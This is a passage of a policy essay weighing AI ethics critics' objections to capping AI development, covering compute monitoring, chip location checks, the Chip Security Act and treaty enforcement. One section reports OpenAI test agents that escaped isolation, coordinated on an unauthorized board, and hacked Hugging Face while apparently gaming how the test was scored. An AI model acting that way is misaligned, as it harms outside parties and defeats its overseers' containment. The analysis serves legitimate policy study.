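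They then argue against non-proliferation, by which they mean policies that limit how many people or states can obtain powerful AI. Their examples are export controls, licenses for building models, and bans on releasing a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it. They make two main objections:

- It would not work for long. The technical knowledge is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and a rich state can easily afford it. As the cost falls, watching data centers becomes less practical, and governments would have to take more and more draconian measures.
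- It would do harm. Fewer companies would make the models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as worms once spread through computers running Windows. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study safety. If the barrier failed, because someone leaked a model for example, society would have neglected its other defenses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there is neither a record of similar events nor an exact model to calculate from. In their view, a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if those beliefs turn out to be false. They therefore favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from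 them. They would fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers, require transparency from developers, build early-warning systems, and strengthen institutions such as the free press.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up by the same two authors from the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains which powers they distrust. It defines a measure as extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance by emergency declaration. The last feature is close to what the Copenhagen School means by securitization. They call American export controls on chips "a modest intervention", because countries often restrict sensitive exports, but they doubt that such controls keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. Publicly available models are at most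 a few months behind the best ones, so non-proliferation delays the spread of these capabilities only by months.

The argument is strong against giving a few trusted companies exclusive control of powerful AI, but weaker against a cap. The plan by Scher and colleagues would restrict the leading American and Chinese developers too, and any number of firms could compete below the limit, so the worry about monopoly mostly disappears. The objections about falling costs, cheating and legitimacy remain.

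A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the authors' case against limiting AI development does not extend to laws against the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. An ethics critic can therefore accept the whole case and still call for all the same conduct rules.

Other writers reject the forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects a profound jump in capabilities within roughly two to ten years and disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not make a technology continuous with earlier ones. It nevertheless says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down at home would weaken the West's defenses while its adversaries sped up. So people can oppose a cap out of either fear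 of AI or skepticism about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Much of the public evidence about AI's progress consists of test scores, and the critics have good reason to be cautious about them. On the podcast, Hanna read out a claim that the best score on SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems, had risen from 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent. She and Bender replied that such tests may not measure useful work, and that the models may have seen the problems in training. An OpenAI audit had already found that leading models had seen some of the problems before, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Of the 138 problems the audit examined, at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct answers.

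The events of July 2026 are harder to discount. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

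This counts against several parts of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor locate the risks mainly in deployment, but these agents did their damage while their developer was testing them. The essay also argues that a badly behaved system would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with more. The July agents did fail in a test, but the failure harmed an outside company. The essay describes a program that played a boat-racing game by circling the same targets for points instead of finishing the race, and predicts that agents trained that way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The July agents also appear to have optimized for the score more than the task, yet they were effective enough to break into a company.

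The episode lends more support to the idea of resilience. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage, OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. The target raised the alarm before the developer knew what its agents had done, which is a reason to fund defenses at the organizations that might be attacked. Better defenses might also have kept the agents out.

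Bender and Hanna could accept all these facts without changing their view of superintelligence. Their podcast guest Nathalie Maréchal, a researcher and human-rights advocate, insisted that the danger in AI comes from people, and Hanna complained that talk of autonomous systems shifts accountability away from whoever connects them to something important. On that account, OpenAI should answer for giving hundreds of agents tools for breaking into computers and failing to contain them, perhaps under a rule on how companies must isolate and report such tests. That would be a conduct rule, but it would apply inside the laboratory, long before a product reached a customer.

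The two marks of extraordinary intervention that concern harm and responsibility would no longer count for much against such a rule, because the harm has happened and the restriction would fall on the company whose agents caused it. A cap would still be largely precautionary, because the attack did not involve a superintelligence or endanger humanity. A cap might have prevented the attack if it had kept the agents from becoming skilled enough to carry it out, but better isolation might have prevented it too. Export controls would have been irrelevant because the agents belonged to an American company.

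### If the forecast is wrong

A critic who wants no cap on AI development because she thinks superintelligence is impossible is consistent, but she is taking a risk if she is wrong. Similarly, a homeowner who refuses to buy insurance because she believes her house cannot burn is consistent, but she could still lose the house.

It would help to know what the critics would accept if they turned out to be wrong. Bender's "never" does not allow for that possibility. Maréchal went a little further on the podcast. She said of a hypothetical AI takeover leading to extinction, "sure, that would be bad", but added that it is made up. She therefore shares safety advocates' goal of avoiding that outcome and denies that the threat is real. She did not say what she would be willing to do if it were.

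Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if future AI is a superintelligence, non-proliferation looks like an appealing measure and "possibly even a necessary one". They also say that their predictions should help people tell whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and that policymakers should be readier to change course. But they name no event that would change their own position. They still think non-proliferation cannot work for long, so if their forecast failed, they might come to believe that it was both necessary and unavailable. It is unclear what they would recommend then.

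Part of their program would make it harder to adopt a cap later. They cautiously favor open model releases, which spread AI's benefits and prevent a few companies from controlling it, but acknowledge that such releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. Unlike a license requirement, which a government can repeal in a year, an open release cannot be undone once thousands of people have copied the model weights. Someone who wants to keep the option of a cap would need to be careful about such releases now, even if she thinks she will probably never use it.

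The charge of inconsistency is stronger against a critic who says she would support a cap if the evidence changed. Premise one is still false of her, because she does not want a cap today. But she has a reason to find out in advance what enforcing one would require and whether she could accept it.

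## Premise two: what enforcing a limit would require

Premise two is that any binding limit on AI development needs compute monitoring, export controls and a treaty that states can enforce. This is nearly true of a global cap, but a government capping only its own country's companies would need much less. Either kind of cap would probably target computing power, because chips are easier to find and count than anything else that goes into a model.

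### Why computing power

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to make an AI model. Anyone can copy a data set or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds, but a chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture, ship and plug in. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, built the standard argument for controlling compute on this difference, though they credit Hwang (2018) with an early version. They list four useful properties:

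- Compute is detectable. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center, which uses a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas a leaked model can spread to anyone.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count the chips and calculate how many operations they can perform.
- Few companies supply it. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

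None of these properties makes compute a matter for the military or intelligence agencies. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to report large training runs, much as banks report large cash deposits. They also discuss a far more intrusive measure, hardware that would block a risky training run unless several parties had agreed to it. The nineteen co-authors disagree about which measures are desirable. They also admit that compute is a poor guide to some dangers, since a small, specialized model can do harm too.

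### The draft superintelligence agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that details what a worldwide cap might involve. They describe the agreement's numbers as best guesses.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Some companies had already passed that level, including China's DeepSeek, whose R1 model used about 4 × 10^24. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and training data to a new international body and get written approval at the site from both US and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will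 be able to do before training it.

A company could ignore these limits if it could hide its machines, so the draft also covers chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Governments would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center.

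The figure of 16 comes from calculating how long training runs would take. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore evade the approval rule quite easily, but breaking the ban would take them a very long time. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily locate a data center with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. They therefore set the limit at a size where they doubt enforcement would be reliable.

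Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly. If they still could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues point to civilian precedents for such close supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and American meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. These examples help the ethics critics because they show that even permanent inspection can be part of ordinary regulation. They are less helpful across borders, because US inspectors have no such authority in other countries.

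The draft would also prohibit or control research that makes training much more efficient, improves AI chips, or lets people train a large model on many scattered machines. Governments could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which they consider few enough to make this monitoring feasible. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

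A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The agreement's executive council could then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, member states could take "Protective Actions" against any country, including those that had never joined. These actions include seizing chips, sabotaging a project by hacking, and destroying AI hardware by military force. A country would have to give up its large clusters before withdrawing from the agreement.

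Under the draft, an inspection based on suspicion needs the consent of everyone on the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own data centers. The draft addresses this weakness by letting both countries watch each other with their own satellites and intelligence agencies. Much of the monitoring in the relationship that matters most to the agreement would thus rely on national-security powers.

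### How to locate a chip

A register of chips is only useful if someone can check it, and GPS is a poor way to do so. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that someone can fake a GPS position with about $200 worth of equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that satellite signals often fail to get through data center walls. Both discuss a different method, timing how long a chip takes to answer a message.

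A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge. The chip answers with a secret key that proves its identity, and the server measures the time for the round trip. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

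The chip is probably nearer than that, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment causes delays. If several servers send challenges, the chip must lie where their circles overlap.

The method is hard to cheat because a chip's owner can delay its answer but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Shanghai is roughly 1,750 km from Tokyo, so a signal in fiber needs at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If a server in Tokyo requires an answer within 10 milliseconds, a chip in Shanghai cannot pass for one in Tokyo. The IAPS paper warns, however, that a verifier who bases expected times on ordinary internet traffic could be fooled by someone with a private, uncongested cable. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes a more cautious calculation, which assumes that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. On that assumption,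 an answer within 10 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

IAPS says the result is accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, which is often enough to identify the country but not the building. It expects a system for catching smugglers to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system's security depends on the key, though, and Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. Another device in a permitted country could then answer in the chip's place. They propose recognizing each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

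Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is doing. A registered chip in a permitted country may be training a model for a customer on another continent. Timing can help enforce an export ban or confirm an entry in a register, but it cannot show that a developer is keeping to a cap.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require checks on the location of exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, mainly because of smuggling. One estimate at the time was that 100,000 controlled chips had been smuggled into China the year before, but AI Frontiers reported that the number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Its chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI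 Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other measures against Chinese access to advanced chips. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on December 3. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

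Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main terms from the March version, which Eastland's sources say has changed little:

- Within a year, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. This could be a timing check, but periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would also qualify.
- Within the same year, it must issue a rule on reporting chips whose mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted them, including cases of tampering.
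- It may later require stronger mechanisms, possibly as late as four years after the law takes effect.
- It may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but does not have to.

Rehman, who has no legal training and wants a stricter law, objects that smugglers could hide chips before a scheduled audit. A more basic limitation is that the Act covers only chips abroad. It would not restrict what an American company trains at home, so it does not cap development and would not be enough to enforce a cap.

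In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account. But around the time of Scott's decision, Eastland reports, the company announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to run Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show US government auditors where the chips are. That makes it difficult to argue that no form of tracking is feasible.

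The other objection is about security and surveillance. AI Frontiers reports that critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to build a way of reading encrypted communications into hardware. They worry that once a government can demand one hidden function in a chip, spies or hackers may exploit it, or officials may demand more. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, answers that a timing check reveals nothing about what a customer is doing, "not even where exactly the chip is". The CAIS Action Fund, which supports such checks, adds that they need only a software update and so introduce no new weakness in the hardware.

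Those answers are convincing about the timing check, because a server that measures only how long an answer took cannot read anybody's data. They are less convincing about what might come later. IAPS mentions "region locking", which would disable a chip or slow it down if nobody could verify its location. Anyone who stole control of that function could shut down other people's computers. An on-site audit would also show an inspector far more than a timing check would. A critic could reasonably accept the timing check and ask Congress to rule out remote shutdown in the same law.

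She might even prefer tracking, because it could replace some of the broader bans. A July 2025 draft of the bill, posted on the House Rules Committee website, suggests that better detection of smuggling could make export controls more flexible and allow larger shipments to partner countries.

### Why a fixed cap becomes harder to enforce

Developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. Suppose a government caps training compute at 10^25 FLOP because of what a model trained with that much compute can do. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability three years later with 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, the developer would need 10^25 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^22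 FLOP.

At the speed given above, the cluster of 16 H100s would need 20 years to perform 10^25 operations. After three years of threefold annual improvement, it could produce an equally capable model in about nine months, or in about five weeks if the annual improvement were sixfold.

Nobody knows what the rate will be. The threefold figure is a historical average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. Progress could also slow. If the compute required only halved each year, the developer in the example would still need about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP after three years.

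If a government leaves its cap at 10^25, the models it permits will become more capable over time. If it lowers the cap to keep the same capability out of reach, it has to monitor many more people. At the threefold rate, the 16-chip limit in the draft agreement would have to fall below a single H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues don't want to lower it that far, because they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so. In large part for this reason, they want to restrict research, which they hope would slow the improvement itself.

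Sastry and colleagues, however, recommend that compute rules exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. If efficiency keeps improving and researchers remain free, a government that respects this exemption will eventually be unable to enforce its original limit. A cap might still be worth having while it works, for example if it gave legislators time to pass laws on data and labor. But a temporary cap would not satisfy someone who thinks superintelligence must never appear before researchers know how to make it safe.

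### What "any" limit covers

Premise two is about any binding limit, and caps can differ a great deal in scope.

| Who is under the cap | What the enforcer must know | Whose activities it must check | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country's firms | How much compute each firm uses in its large training runs, at home or abroad | The few companies that can afford such runs | Fines, court orders, prosecution |
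| Everyone training in one country | Who owns or rents large clusters, and what they run on them | Data centers and their customers, including foreign ones | Searches under a warrant, seizure of equipment, prosecution |
| The whole world | Where all large clusters and new chips are, and what they are doing | Every state with such chips, including states outside the agreement | Diplomatic pressure, trade penalties and sanctions; under the draft agreement, possibly force |

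Premise two is false as stated. The first cap needs neither export controls nor a treaty. The firms could report their training runs, outside auditors could compare the reports with electricity bills and cloud invoices, and employees could inform the regulator if the figures were false. A national cap needs a form of compute monitoring, since the regulator has to find clusters whose owners may not report them, but a legislature could authorize this monitoring by ordinary statute, with warrants and appeals.

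Opponents can reply that such caps would not achieve much. Scher and colleagues roughly estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A national cap cannot prevent people elsewhere from building superintelligence, but it could still achieve a domestic aim, such as limiting how much electricity American companies use for training.

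The opponents would have a much more plausible argument if they claimed that a cap meant to prevent superintelligence everywhere needs compute monitoring, export controls and an enforceable treaty. Even so, the draft agreement uses export controls mainly against countries that have not joined, so these controls would matter less if every country able to build advanced AI joined. Enforcement might also mean trade penalties instead of airstrikes.

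The force needed to enforce a worldwide cap depends again on how much cheating its supporters can tolerate. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a similar record on AI would be disastrous, because they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war. Someone who wanted a worldwide cap to slow job losses could accept a treaty with four violators. She would still need foreign inspectors in data centers, but would have no reason to support bombing those data centers.

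## Premise three: what the critics reject, and why

Premise three is that the ethics critics reject compute monitoring, export controls and enforceable treaties, but their published work supports only a weaker claim. Several of them distrust the officials and companies who would benefit from these instruments, and some doubt the instruments would work. Outright rejection is much harder to find, and three prominent critics have asked governments to consider using export controls more widely.

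### What critics have said about each instrument

In 2025 the AI Now Institute criticized American AI policy for combining investment, subsidies and export controls "to boost the interests of dominant AI firms". It objected to the purpose of the controls but did not call for their repeal, and it noted that limits on chip exports had closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". AI Now's dislike of arms-race talk doesn't show that it opposes export controls as such.

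The clearest evidence against premise three is in *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. Khlaaf and Myers West were at AI Now when they wrote it, and Whittaker had co-founded the institute. The three advise states to consider further restrictions on the use, sharing and export of data and AI models, "whether through export controls or other legislative measures". They also think existing controls on hardware and software may be sufficient. They do reject two narrower policies: using the amount of training compute to decide which models need oversight, and relying on keeping model weights secret.

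In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, comes closest to the position that opponents attack, which is wanting strong regulation while rejecting securitized enforcement. He calls national security "another trump card against democratic deliberation", yet he would accept international agreements that limit the most dangerous AI research. He gives these agreements a single sentence and does not say who would enforce them. This omission leaves his program incomplete but not contradictory, because legislatures can debate and ratify a treaty in public. He also suggests public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources, which might make monitoring easier, since a government that owned a data center could find out who was using it.

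Chip tracking hardly comes up in any of these texts. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose non-proliferation policies in general, but they also oppose the cap that such policies would help to enforce, so they are not rejecting the means to an end they want.

### The race with China

AI Now is suspicious of security arguments because it has watched companies use them. *US-China AI Race* (2023) collects examples from debates over competition, privacy and public spending.

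In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he was prepared to say that a breakup "strengthens Chinese companies". Three years later a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills posed security dangers. The group objected, among other things, that a bill restricting mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former defense officials then sent a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations funded by or linked to the big technology companies.

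The same argument appeared when Congress considered a federal privacy law. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the law could hold American companies back in a "global race with China". AI Now replied that China was regulating its companies too, citing its growing body of data-protection law and its government's competition actions against Alibaba and Tencent.

Talk of a race also helped win public money for AI. One proposal would have given researchers across the United States access to computing power, partly to reduce their dependence on a few companies. But AI Now expected the government to rent that computing power from the same companies.

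According to the AI Now Institute, by 2025 companies were using security arguments to ask for help as well as to resist rules. OpenAI had described a broader right to train on copyrighted material as a matter of national security. Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, has said that companies and officials also use the race to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications".

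Others share AI Now's complaint. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign against AI regulation, including advertisements that called such rules "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen said that when he brought up China, policymakers who had favored regulation began talking about helping American companies win.

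This is good evidence that companies use fear of China to avoid regulation, but it is weak evidence against a development cap, because the companies were asking for less restraint and the same fear works against a cap. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he was afraid of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A treaty that also bound China would take away one of the companies' best arguments. AI Now's evidence therefore counts much more against controls meant to help one country win, which is how Representative Mast described the Chip Security Act, than against similar controls in a treaty meant to stop the race.

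AI Now could answer that governments struggle to separate those purposes. The institute warned in 2023 that once officials treat AI companies as strategic national assets, they will tend to protect the largest ones from being broken up. The worry is reasonable, since a security agency that relied on three companies for information about foreign AI might well object to an antitrust case against one of them. But this is a reason to keep the agency out of competition policy, and it doesn't settle whether someone should count chips.

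### Who would hold the power

Nathalie Maréchal's objection is more about the present US government. In *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026), she accuses many of her colleagues of judging proposals as though they still lived in a functioning liberal democracy. She writes that positions which "would be defensible in a different political context simply aren't at this time".

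Maréchal's example is age verification, which websites can use to keep children away from unsuitable content. A bartender looks at a customer's ID and hands it back, but a website has to collect the ID data or estimate age from a photo of the customer's face. The website could pass on only a yes or no and then delete the data. Maréchal expects many companies to choose whatever is cheapest unless a law requires such safeguards. They may also sell the data to brokers, from whom government agencies can buy information they would otherwise need a subpoena to get. She thinks the Trump administration intends to use such data against its political opponents and other groups it dislikes.

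Maréchal would be willing to debate age verification in a country where she could trust companies and the government to respect people's rights. She thinks Americans should dismiss the idea completely for now.

She does not discuss chip registers or the monitoring of training runs, so applying her argument to them is an inference. It fits chip registers and timing checks less well, because they collect little that a government could use against its opponents. But a regulator looking for hidden training runs might ask cloud companies for their customers' records. An administration that wanted to punish its critics could abuse such requests, or the draft agreement's powers over AI researchers. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that worry more credible.

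Opponents can reply that the same administration also enforces competition law, so a president who wanted to hurt a company could use a merger review as well as an inspection. Maréchal partly attributes the power of technology billionaires to the country's failure to break up monopolies and regulate commercial surveillance, but both remedies require a state strong enough to do damage if its leaders abuse that power.

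She could answer that a company can fight an antitrust case in open court, while officials often hide security decisions from judges. That difference is relevant, but it depends on how a legislature writes the law. Congress could require a warrant for inspecting a data center and let the owner appeal, which would meet at least part of an objection to secrecy. The objection that this administration will ignore whatever safeguards Congress writes would also apply to much of what the critics themselves want from the state.

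The argument also leaves a critic free to support monitoring later, under a government she trusts. Whether waiting is acceptable depends on how soon the danger arrives. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that without enough safeguards, AI could within six to twelve months be able to direct swarms of agents that take over large parts of the internet. Maréchal, who regards an AI takeover as made up, loses nothing by waiting for the next president, but someone who believes Amodei's warning cannot wait that long.

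### The same fear among people worried about extinction

Some people who think AI could cause human extinction also fear the controls proposed to prevent it. They worry that whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips could make an authoritarian government permanent, especially if democracy was already weakening when the controls began. A permanent dictatorship might cause so much suffering that they would consider it as bad as extinction, or worse.

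Supporters of compute controls sometimes answer that governments have monitored uranium for decades without becoming dictatorships, but the skeptics think this comparison fails. Uranium has two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity, and a government can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have an enormous variety of legitimate uses, and the skeptics know of no technical method that would detect only the dangerous ones while preserving everyone else's privacy.

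These skeptics don't necessarily reject all controls. A person can accept some export controls and a requirement that chip suppliers know who their customers are, but still oppose worldwide supervision of every large computation. Scher and colleagues also limit monitoring by exempting consumer computers. The disagreement within the safety community is therefore partly about how much monitoring is too much, and the ethics critics face the same question.

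The skeptics' position seems coherent. They weigh the disaster they want to prevent against another that a particular means of preventing it might cause. An ethics critic may make the same comparison, but she will probably reach a different result because she thinks the first disaster is far less likely, and she won't accept a small risk of tyranny for protection against something she does not expect to happen.

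### A treaty about private companies

Bender objects that an AI treaty, unlike a Cold War arms agreement, would concern private companies, and the objection has some merit. Responsible Statecraft points out that most AI breakthroughs come from industry, unlike those behind nuclear weapons. A president can order the military to dismantle a missile, but generally needs a law and a regulator, and perhaps a court, to stop a company from training a model.

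The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can deal with this. More than 190 states have joined the convention, which came into force in 1997. Each must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to produce or possess chemical weapons. The convention also covers ordinary factories, because many dangerous chemicals have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

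A company that produces enough phosgene has to declare it to its government, which reports to an international organization in The Hague. The organization's inspectors visit privately owned plants. If the owner of an American plant refuses to let them in, the US government can ask a judge for a warrant. International inspection can therefore work through domestic courts, without the secrecy and emergency powers that ethics critics distrust.

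Bender could still say that AI would be a harder case. Nerve agents were never an important commercial product, and the American chemical industry supported the convention. A cap on AI would restrict the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies, which would have strong reason to fight it. Compliance would also be harder to check. A laboratory can identify a banned chemical in a sample, but inspectors would have to infer what thousands of chips had been doing from records, electricity use and network traffic. These are serious practical problems with enforcing a treaty on private companies, but they are not reasons to think that governments cannot make one.

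On the podcast with Bender and Hanna, Maréchal had two other complaints about the nuclear comparison. One was that nuclear weapons exist, while superintelligence does not. States have occasionally banned a weapon before it was in wide use, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995, but engineers already knew how to build those lasers. Maréchal's complaint here would fail if superintelligence turned out to be possible.

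She also complained that nobody discussing nuclear weapons imagines the bombs making decisions, whereas talk of superintelligence obscures the people who build it and profit from it. But a treaty would put legal duties on those people. Anyone who wants developers held accountable for what they build has a reason to favor those duties, whatever they think of superintelligence.

### What chip controls leave out

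Khlaaf and colleagues complain instead that policymakers worry about the wrong military uses of AI. They have concentrated on whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets.

The paper's main example is Gaza, where the Israeli military used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. These systems relied on personal data and made errors, and according to the paper, their use contributed to many civilian deaths. None of the three was a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT. But defense contractors have begun to offer foundation models for similar work. Primer Technologies, for example, advertised a product that would automatically write targeting reports from publicly available information, which is often inaccurate.

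A compute threshold would miss much of this. Biden's executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Khlaaf and colleagues observe that developers have matched the performance of large models with much less compute, and that a small model built for a single military task may do it better than a large general one. They argue that the threshold effectively exempted the military's current uses of foundation models from the order's disclosure rules.

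The critics also doubt that keeping a model's weights secret offers much protection. An attacker can send a model carefully chosen questions and reconstruct some of its training data from the answers. If that data includes personal information about a country's citizens, a foreign intelligence service might extract it without seeing the weights.

The paper therefore recommends that governments begin with the data. It suggests keeping personal information out of the training of commercial models and extending limits on the export of such information to models trained on it. Armed forces may also have to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models, because those models have security flaws that nobody knows how to fix.

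Their interest in export controls fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If a foreign agency can extract data by questioning a model over the internet, banning the company from shipping the model abroad will achieve little. They recognize that such attacks weaken export restrictions, which helps explain why they emphasize removing the data before training. Export controls might still stop a company from supplying a customized surveillance model to a foreign army, so recognizing their limits doesn't amount to rejecting them.

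Supporters of a compute cap can accept most of *Mind the Gap*. A threshold that misses a small targeting model is a bad way to regulate targeting, but it may still catch the very large training runs that safety advocates fear. The gaps it identifies are therefore a reason to add rules on data and military use, and a reason to oppose compute limits only if politicians treat those limits as a substitute for other rules. Khlaaf and colleagues think this has happened, since they complain that debate over compute and weights has crowded out discussion of military uses that are already killing people.

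### How critics have answered calls to stop or slow down

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes Baker as saying that such warnings distract regulators from stolen data, exploited labor and the use of natural resources.

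None of the best-known ethics critics seems to have published a direct reply to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from leading AI scientists to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). But in May 2026, Bender, Hanna and Maréchal reacted to the alliance behind it when they played a clip of Tegmark celebrating a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Tegmark claimed in the clip that 95 percent of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, and Hanna demanded to know which poll he meant.

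Maréchal thought progressives who joined such an alliance were mistaking their enemy's enemy for a friend. She said effective altruists, who fund much of the work on extinction risk, were spending heavily on congressional primaries and think tanks. Her objection is a reason to be careful about the alliance, but it doesn't show whether a prohibition would need inspectors or whether she would accept them.

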